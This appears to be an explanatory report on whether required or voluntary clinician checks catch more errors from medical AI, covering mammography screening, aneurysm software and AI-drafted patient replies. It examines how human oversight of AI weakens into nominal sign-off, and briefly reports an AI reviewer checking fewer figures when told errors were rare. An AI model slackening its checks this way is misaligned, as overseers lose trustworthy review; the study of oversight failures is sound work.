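# Required and voluntary human checks of AI output in medicine: which catches more errors

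## What required and voluntary checks are, and how to compare them

Medical AI systems read X-rays, draft letters and flag patients at risk. They make mistakes, so hospitals and screening programmes rely on clinicians to check the AI's output. In some places a rule requires clinicians to check every case, while in others they decide which cases to check more closely.

Germany's breast-screening programme requires human checks. It invites women aged 50 to 69 and takes four X-ray images, or mammograms, of each woman. At twelve sites, software called Vara MG tagged examinations "normal" if it rated them highly unsuspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,818 examinations, of which 57 percent were tagged normal. Under a binding national guideline, two radiologists must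 still read the images from every examination, whatever the software's rating.

A doctor at UC San Diego Health has more freedom when an AI tool in the electronic health record drafts a reply to a patient's message. The doctor clicks either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a draft to a patient with elbow pain that suggested an X-ray or physical therapy. The doctor kept only the first sentence, explained that an X-ray would probably show little without an acute injury, and asked to examine the patient first. The paper describes no step that would have prevented another doctor from skimming the draft and sending it.

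A *required check* is a review that a rule requires for every case in a defined class. A *voluntary check* is one that the person using the output chooses to make. These terms describe the review, not the AI, so a required review can include an optional AI tool. The German radiologists, for example, had to read every mammogram but could choose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer.

Some rules fall between requiring a check and leaving it entirely voluntary. A California law covers messages about clinical matters that clinics write with generative AI. The Medical Board of California (2024), summarising the bill before it passed, said that such messages must carry a disclaimer unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them. The enacted law keeps an exemption for reviewed messages, according to AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)*. The check is voluntary,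 but a clinic that makes it can omit the disclaimer.

It also matters whether the reviewer is checking a person's work or a machine's. Far more research exists on people checking colleagues, such as a second nurse who checks a syringe, than on people checking machines, such as a radiologist who reads an AI-tagged mammogram. Findings about checking colleagues may not apply to checking machines, because reviewers may trust the two to different degrees and for different reasons.

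### What a rule can demand

A rule can require four separate things: that a check happens, that it is independent of the first answer, that the reviewer makes it before seeing the AI's answer, and that somebody records it. Independence and order are nearly the same with one reviewer and one AI, but they differ when two people and an AI look at the same case. The two German radiologists read independently of each other, and neither saw AI results because the other chose to use the viewer. But the "normal" tag appears in the worklist of anyone who uses the viewer, so that radiologist can know the AI's result before looking at the images.

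A signature or time stamp shows whether a check happened and whether somebody recorded it. Independence and order are harder to inspect because they depend on what the reviewer knew at a given moment, which leaves little trace, and many rules leave them out. In *Breast screening pathway requirements*, last updated in January 2025, the NHS requires double reading of every screening examination in England and requires the responsible reader to enter the result directly on the national computer system. The document does not specify whether the second reader may see the first reader's decision. The European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer also prefers two readers to one in its *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*. In framing the question for that recommendation, it included all double reading, whether "independent or dependent, blinded or not".

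Hospital staff can satisfy a required double check without checking independently. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's units, describes a rule that two registered nurses sign for each medicine. Nurses were short of colleagues and time, and many saw little point in a full second check of a familiar drug for a familiar patient. One asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. Nurses came to collect the two signatures through checks in which the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer, and the researchers judged the process "performative at best".

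A policy that requires independent checks does not guarantee them either. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses made more than 90 percent of the checks, but only about 1 percent were fully independent. Staff may also disagree about what a signature means. At one of the 16 English hospital trusts in *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, the people who wrote the policy meant the second signature to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings, while nurses thought it covered only the contents of the bag or syringe.

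The San Diego drafts have the same weakness as these checks on people. By default, the message includes a line stating that the named doctor "reviewed and edited" the automatic text, and that line would appear even if the doctor had only glanced at the draft.

### The basic terms

*Coverage* is the share of outputs that anyone checks. If a doctor reads 30 of 100 AI drafts and sends the rest unread, coverage is 30 percent. The *catch rate* is the share of errors in the checked outputs that the reviewer finds and corrects. If those 30 drafts contain ten errors and the doctor fixes six, the catch rate is 60 percent. The number of errors caught depends on both. A rule requiring checks can raise coverage to nearly 100 percent, but it affects the catch rate much less.

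An *independent check* is one made without knowing the first answer, as when a second nurse works out a dose from the prescription before hearing her colleague's figure. A *primed check* is made after the reviewer has learned some or all of that answer, as when the colleague holds up the syringe and says "five millilitres, can you confirm?" Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the standard calculation of the theoretical benefit of independence. If each of two people finds 70 percent of the targets and their misses are unrelated, together they find 91 percent (1 − 0.3²). But hiding the first answer does not by itself make the misses unrelated, since two radiologists may both miss a tumour because it is faint.

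Three terms describe ways in which reviewers let errors through:

- *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and overlook evidence against it, as when a radiologist notices distorted tissue and then drops the suspicion because the AI score is low.
- *Social loafing* is lower effort by a person who knows that someone else shares the same task; people pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too.
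- *Erosion* is a fall in the catch rate over months or years while the check is still on record as done, as when a pharmacist who corrected nine errors in ten in January corrects six in ten by December and signs every form in both months.

In breast screening, *double reading* means that two readers examine the same mammogram, which is standard in most organised European programmes according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. In *blinded reading*, the second reader cannot see the first reader's decision, for instance because the screen shows only that a decision exists. In *arbitration*, a third reader decides when one reader wants more tests and the other does not. Some services use a small panel instead, as the English *Arbitration guidance* describes, and in Germany the two readers meet with a head radiologist.

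*Recall* means calling a screened woman back for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan of a shadow on the image. An *interval cancer* is a cancer diagnosed between a negative screen and the next scheduled one. England screens every three years, so a woman with a clear result in 2024 and a diagnosis in 2025 has an interval cancer. Researchers use interval cancers to measure what screening missed, but the measure is imperfect because some of these cancers were not yet visible at screening.

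### Four places for AI in mammogram reading

AI can *replace one of the two readers*. The required human check then shrinks from two people to one, and a person still settles disagreements. Programmes can limit the substitution. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) simulated one workflow at a Scottish centre in which the AI replaced the second reader only when neither it nor the first reader indicated recall. Which reader the AI replaces can also affect sensitivity (the share of cancers found). In the simulations in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, sensitivity dropped slightly when AI replaced the second reader, but there was no evidence of a drop when it replaced the first.

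AI can also *sort cases into single or double reading*. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, describe the Swedish MASAI trial, in which one radiologist read the examinations that the AI rated low-risk and two read those it rated high-risk. Every examination still had a human reader, but the AI's own score determined whether it had a second. Guidelines differ on how far to use AI for this. New Italian guidelines introduce AI to choose between single and double reading, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention*. The European panel suggests keeping two readers and giving them AI support, and suggests against replacing them with one reader and AI. It rates the certainty of the evidence for both suggestions as very low.

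When AI *advises during the read*, the radiologist sees its opinion while forming her own. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), that opinion was a suspicion score from 0 to 100 for the examination, with marks on the suspicious spots. This design almost guarantees that the AI's opinion will prime the radiologist's, and it leaves the most room for automation bias. Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, regard such tools as optional aids whose findings a radiologist may overrule without explaining why in the report, so the report need not show whether she weighed the AI's finding or ignored it.

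Finally, AI can *warn after a reader has called a case normal*. The German software also does this, with a function called the "safety net". If the radiologist finds nothing in an examination that the AI rates as highly suspicious, an alert appears with the region outlined, and the radiologist must accept or reject the suggestion. De Vries and colleagues hid the AI's opinion for longer, until routine double reading and any arbitration were over. They then released it only where the AI favoured recall and the people had not, and human arbiters reviewed those cases again. A late warning cannot influence the first human judgement, but it can only add suspicion, so it does not prevent needless recalls.

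### What a fair comparison needs

To learn whether required checks catch more AI errors than voluntary ones, researchers would have to give the same outputs to similar reviewers under both arrangements. They would also need to know which outputs were wrong, and to count false alarms and the time reviewers spend as well as the errors caught. Most studies do only part of this.

Comparing voluntary and required checks on the same outputs is hard because clinicians who have a choice do not choose at random. In the German study, the AI had tagged as "normal" 59 percent of the examinations that radiologists read with the AI viewer and 53 percent of the rest. Eisemann and colleagues attributed the gap to reading behaviour and reweighted the groups to correct for it. An unadjusted comparison of voluntary and required checks would have the same flaw, and it would probably be worse, because clinicians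 may well check only the cases that worry them.

Reviewers who volunteer can differ from those who don't, too. At San Diego, 52 doctors volunteered for the drafts, and 70 colleagues who did not served as an extra control group. Before any drafts arrived, the volunteers spent a median of 25 or 26 seconds reading a message, against 21 seconds for the others. Tai-Seale and colleagues also randomised the volunteers to an early or a late start, and comparing those two groups is sounder than comparing volunteers with non-volunteers.

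To know which AI outputs were wrong, researchers must either wait for follow-up results or build a test with known errors. De Vries and colleagues did not yet have three years of follow-up for interval cancers, so they could not establish the true sensitivity of either the readers or the AI. Studies also differ in which cancers they count. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* compares six studies, of which two used only cancers found at screening as the standard and four added interval cancers. AI-drafted messages have no equivalent of a cancer registry against which to check them.

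A test set with known answers avoids the wait but can change how people read. In the set Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used, half of the 758 women had cancer, compared with about 6 in 1,000 in the German programme. Their radiologists, reading without AI, found 81 percent of the cancers, compared with 61 percent for the original screeners, but also recalled far more healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually sensed how common cancer was and lowered their threshold.

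False alarms have to count as well as missed cancers, because a reader who recalled everyone would miss nothing. Most recalls are false alarms even in ordinary practice, and in the German study about six in seven of the women recalled turned out not to have cancer. The NHS warns in its *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* that high recall rates cause unnecessary anxiety and burden the clinics that do the further tests. Time also matters, because minutes spent on a compulsory check can't be used for anything else. Eisemann and colleagues could time only the readings made with the AI viewer, so they had no baseline to compare those times with.

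Cymek measured inspection time, targets found and false alarms for people working alone and in pairs. However, her participants searched simulated images in a laboratory and checked one another, not an AI. None of these studies assigned some clinicians to a required check of AI output and others to a voluntary one.

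## Theory: when a required check should catch more errors

Without a direct comparison of the two arrangements, simple arithmetic can at least show which quantities decide between them.

### The basic model

An AI error gets through only if the AI makes it and the reviewer fails to correct it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a paper on how to pay people who check AI output, writes the accuracy of the final output as 1 − p(1 − q). Here p is the AI's error rate and q is the chance that the reviewer finds and corrects an error. The formula assumes that somebody reviews every output. Dropping that assumption gives two counts:

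- Errors caught by a required check = errors × coverage × catch rate
- Errors caught by a voluntary check = errors × share of errors in the cases people choose to check × catch rate

The share in the second line can differ from coverage. If a doctor checks a quarter of the AI's drafts, those drafts might contain a tenth of the errors or most of them, depending on which ones she picks.

Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs, 200 of which contain an error. When checks are required, staff check 95 percent of the outputs and catch 40 percent of the errors in them, or 76 errors. When checks are voluntary, staff check 26 percent of the outputs, but more carefully, and catch 70 percent of the errors in those. If they choose outputs at random, they catch about 36 errors. If they choose outputs that look suspicious, and those contain 60 percent of the errors, they catch 84, more than with required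 checks. The 26 percent matches a rate of optional checking that researchers observed in hospitals; the other figures are invented.

The two arrangements tie when the share equals 0.95 × 0.40 / 0.70, or about 54 percent. This break-even share depends heavily on how well people check under the rule:

| Catch rate under the rule | Errors caught under the rule | Share a voluntary check must reach to tie |
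|---|---|---|
| 70% | 133 | 95% |
| 55% | about 105 | 75% |
| 40% | 76 | 54% |
| 28% | 53 | 38% |
| 19% | 36 | 26% |

In the bottom row, the required check catches only as many errors as someone would catch by properly reading 26 percent of the cases, picked at random.

The required check in the example catches fewer errors only because people do it badly. It also covers nearly all the suspicious cases, so if reviewers still caught 70 percent of the errors there, they would find about 80 of the 120. A handful from the remaining cases would put them ahead of the voluntary check. A voluntary check can therefore catch clearly more errors only if requiring checks makes people worse at reviewing the cases they would have checked anyway.

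The voluntary check causes fewer false alarms. If reviewers wrongly change 1 percent of the correct outputs they look at, the required check produces about 93 needless changes and the voluntary check about 25.

### Whether suspicion leads to the errors

Errors must be about 3.4 times as common in the chosen cases as in the rest to reach the break-even share of 54 percent. The reviewer therefore needs some sign of which cases are likely to contain errors before she starts checking.

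Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a reviewer who glances at each AI draft, notices clues such as vague citations or missing calculations, and estimates the chance of an error. She checks the draft properly only if that chance exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the value of her time, κ is her skill at finding errors and K is the loss if one escapes. When the queue grows, her time becomes more valuable and the threshold rises. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, the average wait in the queue more than doubles and the threshold rises from about 11 to 33 percent. The reviewer then passes drafts that she would previously have checked, just when risky drafts are more common. Bartolucci and Vivo did not fit these numbers to medicine, but the mechanism requires only that the reviewer is busy and free to choose which drafts to check.

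Fluent AI text can also remove the clues that something is wrong. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that a conventional predictive model may assign the wrong probability, whereas a language model can place a false statement inside a convincing explanation, which makes it harder to recognise. Another review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, warns that users may accept such text uncritically, particularly when they lack the expertise or time to verify it. In a simulation described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 19 of 20 primary care physicians sent at least one draft that contained an error.

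*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge AI answers from the text alone. In its two main experiments, 301 participants read questions with a model's explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They tended to overestimate it when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The model's internal probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the participants' estimates did. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects and the models are now old, so a cardiologist reading a draft about heart failure may do better. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found a similar problem among people who checked facts with AI explanations or retrieved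 evidence. When they judged wrongly, their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Choosing cases by suspicion can catch fewer errors than choosing them at random. If the AI's errors look tidier than its correct output, the 26 percent of cases chosen for checking might contain only 15 percent of the errors, and the voluntary check in the example would catch 21 errors.

Better design can help. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded a model's explanations to match its internal confidence, people judged the answers more accurately. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, describes reviewers who inspect the least confident outputs first, and notes that they can't do this if the tool states no confidence. Mammography AI does give a score, but a radiologist who looks hardest at the high scores will find the AI's false alarms and pass over the cancers it rated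 as unsuspicious.

Voluntary checking may also vary sharply between clinicians. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who weigh the benefit of a correct result against the effort of checking. In this model, a very small difference in checking ability can lead one worker to accept AI output unread while a colleague verifies it, even though neither is careless or biased. An average coverage of 26 percent could therefore include some doctors who check most outputs and others who check almost none.

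### What a second reviewer adds

Some rules require two reviewers. If the first catches a share *a* of the errors and the second catches a share *b* of those the first missed, together they catch a + (1 − a)b. Two independent reviewers who each catch 70 percent would together catch the 91 percent mentioned earlier, and Cymek calculates that a third such reviewer would bring the total to 97.3 percent. But if the second reviewer catches only a fifth of what the first missed, the pair catches 76 percent. Out of 200 errors, the second reviewer catches 42 more errors in the independent case and 12 more in the other.

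The same formula applies when the AI is the first reader. Suppose there are 100 cancers, the AI finds 90 of them, and a radiologist working alone would find 70. If her misses are unrelated to the AI's, she will find seven of the ten cancers that the AI missed. But she could find none of the ten, if her 70 are all among the AI's 90, or she could find all ten. Her accuracy when working alone therefore does not determine her catch rate as a checker of the AI, which could be anything from 0 to 100 percent depending on whether the AI's mistakes are of a kind that people notice.

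### Less time for each case

For several possible reasons, the simplest of which is lack of time, requiring checks might lower the share of AI errors that clinicians catch. Each reason remains a hypothesis until researchers test it, using experiments or hospital records, on clinicians who check AI output.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) treats checking as a search. If a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), a law he takes from wartime-era search theory. Each additional minute adds less to that chance than the one before.

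In the invented example, with κ at five minutes, reviewers need about six minutes per case to catch 70 percent of errors, or 261 hours for the 2,600 cases in the voluntary check. The same hours spread over the 9,500 cases that the rule covers allow 1.65 minutes each. The catch rate then falls to 28 percent, and the required check catches 53 errors. Reviewers would need about 404 hours to catch 40 percent. The required check therefore uses 55 percent more staff time in the comparison of 76 errors with 84. At equal hours, the break-even share drops from 54 to 38 percent.

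Even so, many short looks catch more errors than a few long ones made at random (53 against 36), because a search finds the most in its first minute. That result depends on the shape of the curve, and Lijo also tried others. On one of them, a search finds little at first, as might happen if a doctor must open the patient's record before she can compare anything. Many short looks then catch only about 16 errors.

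Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, generalizes the constraint. Real review is possible only if the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs stays within the reviewers' available time. Beyond that limit, reviewers leave some outputs unread or read each one less thoroughly. If a hospital requires a signature on every output, reviewers can't openly skip any, so they are likely to check less thoroughly instead. In Naito's account, reviewers under such pressure keep approving outputs and report the same throughput, but the approval becomes nominal. As evidence, he cites a study of US patent examiners, which found that after promotions that reduced the hours allotted to each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, with lower average validity.

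Naito has not calibrated his model. His main result, that growing volume eventually overwhelms any steady increase in reviewers, concerns fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents and court filings. He excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the institution controls the caseload. Hospital reviewers still have limited time on any given day, but his forecast of ever-growing overload doesn't apply there.

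### Rare errors

Requiring a check of every output also makes errors rarer among the outputs a reviewer sees. In the example, 2 percent of the outputs checked under the rule contain an error, compared with 4.6 percent of those a suspicious reviewer picks. Reviewers could therefore miss a larger share of the errors they see under the rule, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first visual-search experiment on this effect, in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

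Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, keeping the share of cases with cancer at about 1 percent. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The settings also differed in that the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less motivated than they were with apparently real patients.

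*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. This shift causes more misses and fewer false alarms. Professionals showed no significant advantage over novices. The effect was larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which seldom happens in a clinic, and smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Both findings suggest that the laboratory figures may be too high for ordinary practice.

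The effect is also unlikely to explain much of the gap between catch rates of 70 and 40 percent. Caruso and colleagues compared rare targets with targets present in about half of the trials, and the shift grew with the difference in prevalence. The difference between 2 and 4.6 percent is far smaller. Low prevalence is probably a problem for both arrangements, and only slightly worse under the rule. It is also hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those bursts increased false alarms.

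### Less effort for each case

A rule can require a doctor to open every draft, but she still decides how carefully to read it. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. The initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* explains that workers think a careful review will probably find nothing.

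Managers may not notice when doctors catch more or fewer of the AI's errors, because final accuracy barely changes. If the AI errs in 2 percent of cases, raising the catch rate from 40 to 70 percent lifts final accuracy only from 98.8 to 99.4 percent. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the pay needed to sustain any effort grows without limit as the AI improves. Few hospitals pay doctors that way, but under any pay scheme, a doctor who rarely finds an error has little evidence of her care.

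Too much trust in the AI has a similar effect. In Lijo's illustrative example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and a missed error loses 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile if the AI errs in more than about 0.85 percent of cases. If the true rate is 2 percent, a reviewer who knows it should spend a little over four minutes per case and would catch 58 percent of the errors. A reviewer who believes the rate is 0.2 percent has no reason to check, and if a rule requires her to, she may do only enough to sign off. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, which checked far fewer figures when he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were. The test doesn't show whether people respond the same way.

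Social loafing might reduce effort further. In the research that Cymek reviews, people loaf more when nobody can identify or judge their individual contribution, when their partner performs well, and when both do the same work. The last two conditions hold when a doctor must repeat the work of a reliable AI. People loaf less on difficult tasks, because they feel that their contribution is needed, and some work harder to make up for a weak partner. Most of this theory concerns human teams, though Cymek cites recent work suggesting that people also loaf when they work with robots. Her experiments on shared inspection suggest that it also matters whether the second inspector can see the first one's marks.

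Finally, staff may come to treat signing as the task, like the nurses who collected two signatures without a full second check. The Wharton initiative warns that mandatory human review without suitable incentives can create "the illusion of control without the reality". Even a full check can fail if the rejected output is used anyway. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes reviews that only record a rejection from those that stop the rejected output from going ahead.

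### What a rule could improve

A rule could also raise the catch rate. If a hospital schedules time for the check, reviewers no longer have to take it from other patients. In the example, increasing checking time from 261 to 404 hours raises the number of errors caught under the rule from 53 to 76. Protected time would also help voluntary checkers, but managers can plan staffing more easily when they know in advance how many checks there will be.

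Accountability might also help, since the research on loafing implies that people try harder when others can see and judge their contributions. A signature identifies the reviewer but gives little evidence of how well she checked. Evans and colleagues suggest turning their method of inserting known cases into a routine audit, which would measure how many errors each reviewer catches. Such an audit would work especially well with a required check, because a voluntary checker might never open the planted case.

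The clearest advantage of a required check is that nobody has to suspect an error first. Even in the version of the example most favourable to voluntary checking, 80 of the 200 errors are in cases that raise no suspicion. Nobody checks those cases, so all 80 errors get through however skilled the reviewers are. If checks were required, reviewers who caught only a fifth of the errors in those cases would stop about 15.

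## Laboratory experiments with planted errors

Hospitals seldom know what share of AI errors their checks catch, but researchers can measure this in a laboratory. They plant wrong suggestions, or pick real cases that an AI got wrong, and count how many of the errors reviewers correct.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which helped establish the system's credibility, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

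| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column shows the catch rate. On average, inexperienced radiologists corrected two or three of the 12 wrong suggestions, and very experienced radiologists corrected five or six. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made the mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

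The experiment doesn't show how much of this failure the suggestions caused. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these readings with readings made without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to grade even without AI. Radiologists scored 80 percent when the suggestion was right, but that score can't serve as the baseline because the right suggestions may have raised it.

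The results are also hard to apply to a clinic, because the AI was simulated and no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez adds that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. It's unclear which way this distorts the catch rate. Radiologists who see an error in nearly a third of cases have more reason to distrust the system than those who see one a month, so they might catch more. But the researchers chose these errors, and a real AI may go wrong on different kinds of images. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can follow wrong advice, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do so at work.

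### Real errors by commercial AI

Later experiments used mistakes that commercial software had actually made, and compared the same readers' work with and without the software. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists search 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with the software's markings and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

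The three least experienced readers rated the harmless spots "certainly not present" for aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the software and in seven with it. With the software, they also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times, up from nine. The three most experienced readers gave the "certainly not present" rating 19 times both with and without the software. The middle group's count fell from 18 to 14 with the software, which could be chance.

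The software also helped the beginners, who found 69 percent of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Readers at every level worked faster, and the average time per scan fell from 179 to 136 seconds.

A reader can recognise a false alarm and still not correct it. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it, in which case the patient would still have the extra scan.

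Kim and colleagues selected scans on which the AI had raised false alarms, so they did not test what happens when it overlooks an aneurysm. Many readers in the study showed little concern about missed aneurysms because they trusted that the manufacturer had designed the software to miss very few.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how cancers missed by AI affect mammogram readers. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 examinations without AI and again six weeks later with it. Their median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the AI had missed was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it.

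This is close to a direct comparison of independent and primed checks of the same AI errors. The main weakness is that the readings with AI always came second, so other differences between the two sessions may have contributed to the drop. The size of the drop is also uncertain because there were only ten readers and 14 missed cancers.

On 14 other examinations, the AI had raised a false alarm. The readers correctly cleared 39 percent of these women with the AI's help and 21 percent without it. One possible explanation for both results is that the AI made the readers less inclined to recall anyone, so they missed more of the cancers it had not marked but also recalled fewer healthy women. The eye-tracking results suggest only a small change in how the readers searched. On the cancers that the AI had missed, they fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without.

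The reader study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues in Sweden shows a similar shift and suggests that a second human reader does not necessarily prevent it. Two radiologists read every examination, the second without knowing the first one's answer, and they discussed any case that either had flagged. They did this first without AI and later with it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23 among 379 women with cancer. False alarms among the 379 healthy women fell from 124 to 53.

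After seeing the AI's output, the first reader dropped 66 suspicions and added one, while the second dropped 102 and added four. Of the dropped suspicions, 25 of the first reader's and 32 of the second's concerned women who had cancer. The readers worked independently, but both saw the same AI's output, so it could lead both to miss the same tumour. They also read faster, averaging 13 seconds per examination instead of 21.

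The NHS readers' figures of 39 and 71 percent don't confirm the invented catch rates of 40 percent for required checks and 70 percent for voluntary ones, although they happen to be close. The 71 percent comes from readers who had not seen the AI's answer, whereas a doctor who chooses to check an AI output has usually seen it already. Seeing the AI's answer first can therefore lower the catch rate for both required and voluntary checks. A rule that made people read the images before seeing the AI's answer might recover some of the loss.

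### Experience, warnings and training

If experience protected people from wrong advice, a rule could simply require a senior reviewer. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found that experience gave strong protection among 20 radiology residents in Turkey. The residents read 15 fictional cases, written by ChatGPT and reviewed by two breast radiologists. Each case had two versions, one with a fitting AI estimate of cancer risk and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version of each case.

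Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77 percent of cases when the estimate was correct and 45 percent when it was wrong. In the cases that described a cancer, their accuracy fell from 92 percent with a correct estimate to 48 percent with a wrong one. Residents in their last two years, all of whom had completed a rotation in breast imaging, chose the right management in 91 percent of all cases when the estimate was correct and 89 percent when it was wrong.

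The senior residents may have found these errors easy to spot. The wrong estimates differed from the fitting ones by a median of 41 percentage points, and about half of the estimates were wrong. The cases were written descriptions, so the residents didn't have to find tumours in images. Experience helped less in the mammogram experiments, where Dratsch's very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions and the NHS readers missed most of the cancers that the AI had missed.

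The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Seniors gave the fitting estimates a median of 5 and the wrong ones a median of 1, while juniors gave them 4 and 3. Voluntary checking works only if people suspect the right cases. The seniors did, but they had read each case before rating the estimate. A doctor who decides from the estimate alone whether to read the case would lack the information that made the seniors suspicious.

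Warnings may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even when told the system was unreliable.

Training did not prevent the problem either in a trial that Sánchez describes. Its 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received language model advice with serious errors in three of six written cases, while the other group received unmodified advice. Doctors could consult the model as they wished. Those who received the planted errors reasoned less accurately than the other group. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors without eliminating it.

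Reviewers can also fail by not using good advice. In another trial in Sánchez's review, researchers gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Half the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the usual reference sources, while the rest had only those sources. Doctors with GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent, against 74 percent for the others, while the model alone scored 92 percent. The researchers suggested that doctors might have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but did not test these explanations. A rule that makes doctors more sceptical of AI could therefore lead them to catch more errors but also reject more correct answers.

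### Drafts with planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, to 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area (PCMed Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts, and they checked whether the doctors had removed them before "sending" the replies.

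According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to sufficiently address the errors in the AI drafts. If that range covers the four drafts, 25 to 35 percent of the doctors caught each error. Doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited. Even so, three quarters of the doctors considered the AI drafts safe.

These figures imply that four to eight doctors edited each faulty draft without adequately correcting the error. A hospital that treated any edit as evidence of a careful check would have counted those replies as properly reviewed. The results don't show whether the doctors would have made fewer errors in replies they wrote themselves.

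*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded conversations, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice that something is absent. If a draft leaves out a drug allergy, for example, no sentence on the screen is wrong. Yet human review can work well. The same paper cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. It also cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

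Of these experiments, the message simulation most resembles voluntary checking, since doctors could read a draft closely or just skim it. Its results combine coverage and catch rate in one figure, because a doctor who sent an error unedited may have read the draft and missed the error, or may hardly have read it. The imaging experiments more closely resemble required checking, because participants had to give an answer for every case, so coverage was complete by design.

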